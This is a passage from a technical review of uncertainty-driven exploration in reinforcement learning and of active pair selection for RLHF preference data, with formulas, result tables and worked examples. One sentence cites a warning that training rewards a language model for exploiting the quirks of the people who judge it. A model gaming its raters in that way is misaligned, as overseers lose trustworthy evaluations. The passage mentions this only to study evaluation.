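$$J_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda_n \lVert \sigma_n(s_t, a_t) \rVert\right],$$

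where the states follow the mean prediction plus noise. The constant $\lambda_n$ converts uncertainty into units of reward.

At $\lambda_n = 0$, the agent is greedy and explores only by accident. As $\lambda_n$ grows without limit, the task reward stops mattering and the agent only explores, as with Plan2Explore. OPAX, an earlier method from the same research group, also works without a task reward. It looks for the policy that would gain the most information under the most favourable dynamics consistent with the data. Sukhija and colleagues say that OPAX has a theoretical guarantee but is impractical for large problems.

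OPAX and similar optimistic methods are difficult to use because they must search over possible dynamics. The most efficient known approach treats the model's error as an extra set of controls, one for each state variable. For the humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 controls, the planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step. SOMBRL plans with only the mean prediction and adds one term to the reward, so it can use any existing planner.

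The extra term nevertheless makes the agent optimistic. A policy's return under the mean prediction can differ from its true return by at most a multiple of the uncertainty along its path. If $\lambda_n$ is large enough, the bonus covers this gap, so $J_n(\pi)$ is at least the true return $J(\pi)$ for every policy. For the best policy $\pi^*$ and the chosen policy $\pi_n$, it follows that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) \le J_n(\pi_n) - J(\pi_n).$$

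The right-hand side is at most a multiple of the uncertainty along the chosen path. A bad episode must therefore pass through uncertain states, and its data reduce that uncertainty. Summing over $N$ episodes gives a total regret of order $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma_N$ is the maximum information gain for the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel, $\Gamma_N$ grows very slowly, so running four times as many episodes roughly halves the average regret per episode.

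The guarantee requires continuous dynamics, a bounded reward and noise of a known form. The true dynamics must also belong to the family of functions that the chosen kernel can represent, with a known limit on their complexity. The proof covers Gaussian processes and could extend to other models with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. Most of the experiments used neural networks, whose calibration no one had established, and set $\lambda_n$ with an automatic rule instead of the theoretical formula. The theorem therefore supports the design of SOMBRL but does not guarantee its performance in those experiments.

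### When the bonus helps

SOMBRL helped most when rewards were rare or actions had a cost. With ensembles as dynamics models, it solved versions of the mountain car and cart-pole tasks that gave reward only near the goal, while two greedy methods, one based on PETS, failed. It also improved results on the humanoid. For tasks with image inputs, Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to Dreamer, an established world-model agent. Performance was about the same on most tasks and better on two, including the Atari game Venture, in which Dreamer alone never scored.

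Greedy planning failed in a different way when large actions incurred small penalties. Dreamer avoided the penalty by barely moving, so it never discovered the reward, while the version with the bonus explored enough to find it.

The same thing happened on a real radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space for a sparse reward. The comparison method, which had no bonus, used a Bayesian neural network with simple physics built into its prior. It learned the manoeuvre in only one of five attempts and ended up leaving the car where it was in the others. With the bonus, the car learned to park in 20 episodes. In simulation, with the original reward, which gave more guidance along the way, the methods with and without the bonus performed about equally well.

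### Uncertainty as a weight

Adding a bonus to an estimated reward has a weakness when the agent must also learn what the rewards are. An estimate based on one or two visits may be badly wrong, and planning spreads the error to every state that leads there. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, shift weight from the estimated reward to the uncertainty instead:

$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}(s, a) = \big(1 - P_U(s,a)\big)\, \hat{r}(s, a) + P_U(s,a)\, \mathcal{E}(s, a).$$

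Here $\hat{r}$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the combined epistemic uncertainty about the transition and the reward, and $P_U$ is $\mathcal{E}$ divided by its largest possible value. If that largest value is 2 and the uncertainty at some state is 1.6, then $P_U$ is 0.8. If a chance observation then raises the estimated reward from 0 to 0.8, the total with an additive bonus rises from 1.6 to 2.4, while the EUBRL reward rises only from 1.28 to 1.44. As the agent gathers data, $P_U$ falls and the EUBRL reward depends increasingly on the estimated reward.

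Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on problems small enough to list every state. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, on two classic problems: the chain, where actions sometimes have the wrong effect, and the loops, where they never do.

| Method | How it explores | Chain | Two loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | No exploration bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Thompson sampling | Plans in one sampled model | 3,158 | 377 |
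| RMAX | Assumes the highest reward for unknown actions | 3,090 | 394 |
| BEB | Adds a bonus based on visit counts | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | Shifts weight to uncertainty | 3,473 | 395 |

On the loops, methods that don't explore do clearly worse, but the best methods have similar scores. On the chain, an older method that adds a variance bonus scored 3,465, and its difference from EUBRL was well within the random variation between runs. EUBRL's advantage was clearer on larger problems with rare rewards. Thompson sampling became inefficient on those problems, probably because it drew new models too often and kept exploring when it was close to a solution.

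Exploration depends heavily on the prior. Ma and Lee constructed a choice between two options in which the prior puts high confidence in a wrong estimate. The computed uncertainty is low from the start, so the agent can keep choosing the worse option indefinitely. Exploration can also fail with a common prior that estimates uncertainty from the variation in observed rewards. If an option always gives the same reward, the variation is zero, and the uncertainty can vanish before the agent has learned enough.

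### Thompson sampling with Gaussian process dynamics

Thompson sampling needs no bonus or weight. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version for continuous states. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one joint sample of the dynamics and rewards from a Gaussian process posterior. It computes the best policy for that sample by working backwards from the last step, follows that policy for the whole episode, and then updates the posterior.

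The proof is harder than for a single decision because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow. This makes it a function of a function, so it no longer has a Gaussian distribution even if the dynamics do. Bayrooti and colleagues bound the resulting error by assuming that value functions are smooth, with limited slope and curvature. This assumption is strong because, as Jung and Stone had pointed out, choosing the best action at each step often produces value functions with sharp discontinuities, even when the dynamics are simple.

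The guarantees for the three methods cover different problems. In the table, $T$ is the total number of steps, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

| Method | Problems covered | Regret, apart from logarithmic factors | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMBRL | Continuous states, $N$ episodes of fixed length | $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$ | Dynamics that a known kernel can represent; bounded reward |
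| Thompson sampling | Continuous states, episodes of fixed length | $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$ | Dynamics and reward drawn from a known Gaussian process; smooth value functions |
| EUBRL | Finite states and actions, no resets | $\dfrac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \dfrac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | Bounded reward; a suitable prior and scale for the uncertainty |

EUBRL's bound matches the best that any method could achieve, but only after about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With 100 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 400 million steps. The guarantee therefore describes how regret grows in the long run and gives little information about the short runs in which saving data matters most.

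Bayrooti and colleagues tested their theory on simulated problems with two state variables. When they drew the environments from the same Gaussian process that the agent used, average regret fell over 1,000 episodes, and the smooth squared-exponential kernel did best. In navigation tasks that gave a reward only near the destination, that kernel did worse than rougher ones because the true reward changed abruptly. In a maze, one of the rougher kernels had much lower regret when it also modelled the correlations between the reward and the components of the next state.

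## Choosing pairs of answers for human comparison during training

An agent exploring a maze usually gets its reward from the environment, but a chatbot can't, because no formula measures how helpful an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's choices instead. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the language model then trains to write answers that score highly.

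Most projects sample both answers at random from the language model, so people spend time comparing answers that hardly differ, or a good answer with an obviously bad one. A learner that can estimate its epistemic uncertainty about the answers' scores can select more useful pairs to compare.

### From choices to scores

Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$:

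$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip. The learner chose which clips to compare by training several reward models on different resamples of the data and picking the pairs on which their predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues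 called this a crude approximation to the value of a query, and in some tasks it made performance worse.

### Learning only the reward model

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) first applied this approach to language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They trained only the reward model and kept Gemini Nano, a small Google model, fixed. Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the learner picked two for comparison. In the test, Nano again wrote 100 answers, the reward model picked the best, and that answer was compared with a single ordinary answer from Nano.

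The choices came from a simulator, a larger reward model built on Gemini Pro and trained on human choices. If run twice on the same pair, it would choose the same answer only about 62% of the time, which is the rate expected if one of the two answers had about a 75% chance of being chosen each time. Much of the uncertainty about a choice is therefore aleatoric.

The experiment compared four ways to pick the pair. Passive selection takes two random answers. Boltzmann selection is more likely to pick answers that a single reward model scores highly. Infomax uses an ensemble of ten small networks and takes the pair for which the networks' predicted choice probabilities vary most. Double Thompson sampling draws one network and takes the answer it scores highest, then keeps drawing until a network scores a different answer highest, and takes that answer as the second.

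In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many choices to match what passive selection achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining the scores of answers that were already clearly poor. Boltzmann selection, the best rule without an uncertainty estimate, also fell well short. The gains from adding networks to the ensemble levelled off at about ten.

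### Epistemic neural networks

A reward model with billions of parameters is too large to train a hundred times. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that needs less computation. An epistemic neural network takes a random input $z$ along with the usual one. The variation in its output as $z$ changes represents epistemic uncertainty.

Unlike a forecast for a single label, a joint forecast for two labels of the same input can separate epistemic uncertainty from noise, because the first label changes the forecast for the second only if some of the uncertainty is epistemic. Osband and colleagues proved that a network can forecast single labels well and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, while good joint forecasts lead to near-optimal decisions. The reward models of Dwaracherla and colleagues fit this pattern, since the ensemble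 predicted single choices about as well as the single network but was much better at joint predictions.

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) uses an epistemic neural network as the reward model while the language model is also learning. A large shared network, the backbone, processes the prompt and the answer and feeds small networks called heads. The main head gives the best single estimate of the score. The other heads form 100 pairs, each with one head that has fixed random weights and one that learns. The index $z$ selects a pair, and the program adds the two heads' outputs. The extra heads together add less than 5% to the original model's nine billion parameters.

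### What the fixed networks are for

The fixed heads keep the ensemble members' predictions different for answers unlike those in the training data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced the idea. Each member's prediction is the sum of a fixed head and a learning network, and training adjusts only the learning network, to make the sum fit the data. The sums are therefore nearly the same where there are data, but differ elsewhere because nothing there makes the learning network cancel the fixed head.

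For example, the choices so far might imply that the first of two familiar answers leads by 0.3. If one member's fixed head puts that answer ahead by 0.8, its learning head has to contribute −0.5. If another member's fixed head puts it behind by 0.5, its learning head has to contribute 0.8. Both members then predict a lead of 0.3. For two unfamiliar answers, the fixed heads might give leads of 1.1 and −0.7, and if the learning heads add little, the members still disagree.

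An ordinary ensemble has no such safeguard. If an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving no disagreement to guide exploration. Dropout has a different fault, because its spread stays the same when every training record is repeated a thousand times, whereas a true posterior would narrow.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, the 2018 paper proves that each sum is an exact draw from the posterior if each member trains on its own randomly perturbed copy of the data. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In the DeepMind design, all 100 learning heads also train on the same choices, so they differ only because their fixed weights and initial weights are random.

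### One round of training

Each round of the DeepMind algorithm has five steps:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, the 100 ensemble members predict the probability that the first answer wins. The program selects the pair for which these probabilities vary most.
3. A simulator chooses the better answer in each of the 64 selected pairs.
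4. The program updates the main reward model with these choices. It then freezes the backbone and updates each of the 100 learning heads.
5. The language model trains on the selected pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, then on another 64 prompts that need no new choices.

The table shows how step 2 works, with four ensemble members instead of 100.

| Pair of answers | Predicted probability that the first wins | Average | Variance |
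|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| One clearly better | 0.95, 0.90, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.0004 |
| Different in substance | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0950 |

The program would select the third pair, although its average forecast equals that for the nearly identical answers. The variance here is the epistemic term of the variance decomposition.

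Disagreement about the scores counts only if it changes the predicted chance that one answer beats the other. If one member scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, both predict a 73% chance that the first wins, so the variance is zero.

Asghari and colleagues give a real example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among the 16 answers, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

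Uncertainty plays no part in step 5, which uses only the main head. When the language model has written $y$ and the alternative is $y'$, the strength of the push towards $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

and a further term keeps the language model close to a reference version of itself. The small positive constant $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, turned out to be essential. Without it, the language model improved for a while and then its performance collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

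### Online training and uncertainty

The experiments used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 200,000 training prompts. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data simulated the human choices. The experiments measured success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the simulator prefers the trained model's answer to that of the model before RLHF. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 choices.

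That tenfold saving combines the effects of two changes, training online and selecting pairs by uncertainty. Four methods help to separate them:

| Method | Language model that writes the answers | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A new model after every 400 batches of choices | Random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every batch | Two of 16 answers at random |
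| Online with uncertainty | The current model, updated after every batch | Highest variance among 120 pairs |

Periodic and plain online training both improved on offline training, but neither matched the full method, according to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. Online training helps because people judge the kind of answers the model writes now, not those it wrote before training. Periodic training gets this benefit late. If its batches also hold 64 choices, it first replaces the language model after 25,600 choices, and by then the full method has already matched the best offline result.

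The improvement from plain online training to the full method is the best available measure of what uncertainty adds, although tests on fixed preference datasets are evidence against a benefit. Some of the improvement may come from the full method's larger head on the main reward model, which has two hidden layers instead of a single linear layer. None of the four methods picked pairs by the answers' scores alone, as Boltzmann selection did in 2024. A control that did so would show whether the learner needs an uncertainty estimate or just a better rule than random selection.

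The DeepMind algorithm won the new comparison with the same rule that infomax used when it lost in 2024, which is to select the pair with the highest variance in choice probability. However, the new comparison did not include double Thompson sampling. One possible but untested explanation for the different results is that the language model now changes as it learns. It stops writing the poor answers on which infomax used to waste queries, so information about any of its 16 answers is more likely to be useful.

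### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, in which one million choices under the full method would match one billion under offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and extended the curves far beyond the data. The constant $a$ is the number of choices at which the win rate is 50%, and $b$ governs how quickly losses become rarer after that. With $b = 0.1$, for example, doubling the number of choices would cut the share of lost comparisons by about 7%.

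Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to $n^{\,b/b_{\text{off}} - 1}$, where $b_{\text{off}}$ is the offline exponent, so the projection is sensitive to the ratio $b/b_{\text{off}}$. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at one million, the ratio must be about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the gain at one million would be about 230. A gain of 1,000 at one million choices also implies a comparison with offline training on one billion choices, about 5,000 times as many as it received in the experiments.

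The curve also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. With a larger model that keeps learning, the win rate should level off later, but nobody knows how much later.

The Weekly Salt considers the tenfold saving well supported within the simulator but the projection much weaker, since no person judged any of the answers. The same kind of simulator supplied the choices and measured the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF for language models, warns that using the same people to train and evaluate a model is "perilous", because training rewards the model for exploiting their quirks. It reports that the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons,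 but with their hired labellers on only 38% for one task and 46% for another. Uncertainty about a simulator's scores may be a poor guide to uncertainty about what a varied group of people wants.

### Deciding which prompts need a label

The DeepMind algorithm requests one choice for every prompt, even if the ensemble is almost sure of the result for all 120 pairs. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) requests a choice only for prompts on which its ensemble disagrees. Those prompts go to an oracle, whose labels the experiment treats as correct, and the ensemble labels the rest.

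AERO builds on SEA, the method of *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which applies Thompson sampling to the scores while the language model learns. Since an exact posterior over the scores is out of reach for nearly all large reward models, both methods use an ensemble. AERO's has 20 heads on a shared encoder. In each round the language model writes 20 answers to each of 128 prompts, and every head votes for its favourite answer. If $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$, the disagreement is the vote entropy

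$$-\sum_j \hat{p}_j \log \hat{p}_j.$$

The entropy of the heads' votes is zero if all 20 heads vote for the same answer, 0.33 nats if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 nats if they split 10 to 10. Unlike the variance rule, it is not affected by disagreement about answers that no head would choose.

The threshold adapts to each batch, much as VASP's does in atomic simulations. AERO splits the sorted vote entropies into a low and a high group at the point that maximizes $w_0 w_1 (u_0 - u_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the groups' shares of the batch and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their averages. Between 19% and 66% of prompts fell in the high group. Because the rule only compares prompts within a batch, it would still send some to the oracle if vote entropy were close to zero for all of them. Every prompt goes to the oracle during the first eight rounds, when the heads have had little training.

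For a prompt in the high group, AERO picks one answer by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the answer whose score difference from the first varies most across the ensemble's heads. For a prompt in the low group, it picks the pair the ensemble is most confident about. The language model learns from both the oracle's labels and the ensemble's, but the ensemble learns only from the oracle's, so it cannot reinforce its own mistakes.

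The table gives final win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent and corrected for answer length, with the number of oracle labels in brackets. In this benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Online DPO trains the language model on random pairs of its own current answers, without a reward model.

| Language model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
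|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and matched or slightly exceeded its scores. Only its lead on Qwen is clear, and the largest model had a single run. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the trained 8-billion-parameter models were hardly distinguishable from their starting model after a correction for style.

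The most useful control sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Over three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate at every label budget, so disagreement helps identify the prompts worth labelling. The automatic threshold may send too many prompts to the oracle. In one run, Singhal and colleagues sent only the 15% with the most disagreement. After 500 rounds, with the oracle itself as judge, the model had a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, compared with about 64% for AERO with roughly 27,000.

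Agreement among the heads was a weaker sign of accuracy than the method's design suggests. The ensemble labelled only the pairs it was most confident about, but when Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of these labels, just 76.4% matched the oracle's. The heads share one encoder, so they can make the same mistakes.

AERO also drops pairs for which most heads predict near-even odds, on the assumption that the choice between such answers is mostly noise. The oracle in this experiment always labels a given pair the same way, so there is no such noise, and the filter instead removes pairs whose labels the heads have not learned to predict. Turning it off made little difference, but the filter might matter more with human raters, who contradict one another.

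AERO used fewer labels than online DPO but more computation. Over three runs with the smallest model, AERO used 81,800 labels and about 160 hours of GPU time, while online DPO used 192,000 labels and 67 hours. Most of the extra time went into writing and scoring 20 answers per prompt instead of two.

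## Choosing pairs of answers for a fixed preference dataset

The DeepMind algorithm and AERO choose comparisons for a language model that is still learning. Many developers instead build one dataset of labelled pairs and use it to train several models, which need not have written the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at ETH Zurich on whether uncertainty helps to choose pairs for such a dataset. Models fine-tuned on the pairs with the most uncertain outcome were worse than models fine-tuned on pairs selected at random.

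### From thirty answers to one labelled pair

Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each of about 60,000 prompts. An epistemic neural network with 20 small heads on a frozen reward model then scores every answer. The average of the heads' outputs is the estimated score $r$, and their standard deviation $\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty.

A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers. A large Qwen3 model rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the higher average becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected". After every 64 prompts, the program retrains the heads on the pairs collected so far.

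The finished dataset has two uses, which Melikidze and colleagues tested separately on the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. One is to train a new reward model. The other is to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the chosen answer $y^+$ more probable relative to the rejected answer $y^-$, measured against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by minimising

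$$-\log s\!\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad s(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

### Five selection rules on one prompt

Each rule starts from a range of plausible scores for every answer, from $r - \beta\sigma$ to $r + \beta\sigma$. The probability that one answer beats another is lowest when the first answer's score is at the bottom of its range and the second's is at the top, and highest when these positions are reversed.

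Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one wins:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of winning probabilities.
- Double Thompson sampling, which did best in the 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano, takes the top answers from two random draws. Here each draw picks every answer's score uniformly from its range.
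- MaxMinLCB finds each answer's lowest winning probability against its toughest rival. It takes the answer for which this value is highest, together with that rival.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that look for a large difference in quality:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer in one random draw and the lowest-scoring answer in another.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer has the highest possible probability of beating the other.

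Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a prompt has three answers, A, B and C. Their estimated scores are 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0, respectively.

| Pair | Lowest probability that the first wins | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| A against C | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| B against C | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

InfoMax picks B and C, the two answers with the most uncertain scores, while MaxMinLCB picks A and B. In the worst case for each answer, A beats B 40% of the time, B beats A 8% of the time, and C beats A 2% of the time.

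Double Thompson sampling also picks A and B, because C's score never exceeds 0.5 and A's is always at least 1.6. If repeated draws keep giving the same top answer, the method picks the second answer at random. DeltaUCB picks A and C, and DRTS picks the same pair about 92% of the time.

### Results for fine-tuning and reward modelling

Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with four heuristics that use no uncertainty estimate. Random selection picks any two answers. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge rate four random answers, then pairs the highest-rated with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 answers and pairs the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and treats the larger model's answer as the better one.

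In the table, the fine-tuning column shows the average gain on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. The next column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Both use a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last two columns use the judge's ratings.

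| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuning gain | Reward model gain | Average rating of chosen answer | Average gap to rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 | 4.75 | 0.94 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 3.32 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 1.63 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 0.51 |
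| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 0.18 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.59 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in fine-tuning and 0.02 in reward modelling as significant. InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its lead of 0.019 in reward modelling falls just short of the threshold. On three other sets of prompts, it led random selection in reward modelling by 0.021 and 0.031 on two and trailed by 0.054 on the third. Over all four sets, InfoMax averaged 0.287 and random selection 0.283, so there is little sign that choosing pairs by uncertainty alone helped the reward model either.

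DeltaQwen beat both quality-gap rules on fine-tuning, but its lead over DRTS came entirely from the benchmark of general answer quality. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained 0.083 on average and DeltaQwen gained 0.077. DeltaQwen was by far the worst choice for training a reward model.

The quality-gap rules' gains in reward modelling are less secure than they appear in the main table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS had an average gain of 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as random selection. In fine-tuning, the two rules averaged 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. These averages are probably lower than the main table's figures partly because the table gives each rule's best result from up to 12 ensemble settings, chosen by benchmark score separately for reward modelling and fine-tuning. Random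 selection has no ensemble settings to tune.

Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the quality-gap rules were better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 pairs chosen at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset built without active selection. Active selection reduces the number of labels needed, but every prompt still needs 30 answers. Generating those answers took about 600 GPU hours, compared with 32 for selecting the pairs.

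### Why a quality gap might help

Melikidze and colleagues argue that the pairs that best reduce uncertainty about scores, or best identify the top answer, differ from the pairs that best train a language model. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers but paired them with answers almost as good. InfoMax favoured small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. Even the preferred answers in its pairs had an average rating of 3.67, below the 4.04 average for answers picked at random.

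The quality-gap rules build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. In a simple test, they trained a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two, and its average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered its average to 4.4.

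Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. Performance rose with the average gap in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model with either of the next two largest made the trained model worse, possibly because DPO was lowering the probability of answers much better than the trained model's own. This could also explain the poor results of double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB. The levelling off fits the ETH results less well, since gaps of nearly 3 worked much better there than gaps of nearly 1. But Geng and colleagues averaged over pairs in which the smaller model sometimes gave the better answer, so the two scales are not directly comparable.

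*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers a rival explanation, in which the quality of the chosen answer matters most and a large gap between the two answers helps mainly by raising that quality. That fits the failure of InfoMax. But double Thompson sampling had better chosen answers than DRTS and yet less than a fifth of DRTS's fine-tuning gain, so the rejected answers must matter too. According to the paper, DPO still learns little from two nearly identical answers.

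The closest thing to a direct test came from changing which models wrote the answers. DRTS gained 0.112 in fine-tuning with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest, whose answers were nearly all good. In *Decomposing the Delta*, a separate study of mathematical reasoning, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality matched or beat the full set of 16,500.

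In theory, a reward model should instead learn less from pairs with very different scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information that one choice gives about a score difference is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. This product is 0.25 for equal scores but only 0.045 for scores that differ by 3. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) accordingly recommends varied pairs with moderate differences. Yet MaxMin and DeltaUCB, which look for extreme differences, did best on RewardBench 2 in the main table. The ETH results therefore support only part of the explanation, because InfoMax's pairs were bad for fine-tuning but not especially good for the reward model.

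### When a gap teaches the wrong thing

DeltaQwen's poor reward models have a plausible cause in the way it pairs answers. If the same two models always supply the chosen and rejected answers, any difference in their style predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a classifier which looks only at one stylistic feature is right with probability

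$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time without judging quality at all.

Curci and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo model on answers from several models, ranked by a judge, and its average benchmark score rose by 4.8 percentage points. When the answers to the same prompts came from a fixed pair of models instead, the score fell by 0.14 points, averaged over several such pairs. DeltaQwen's success with DPO at ETH therefore does not reliably predict results with other starting models and prompts.

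### Other training algorithms

Melikidze and colleagues also fine-tuned models with two alternatives to DPO. IPO maximizes the win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO compares answers by a score that corrects for their length. The table gives average gains on the same four benchmarks.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
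| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

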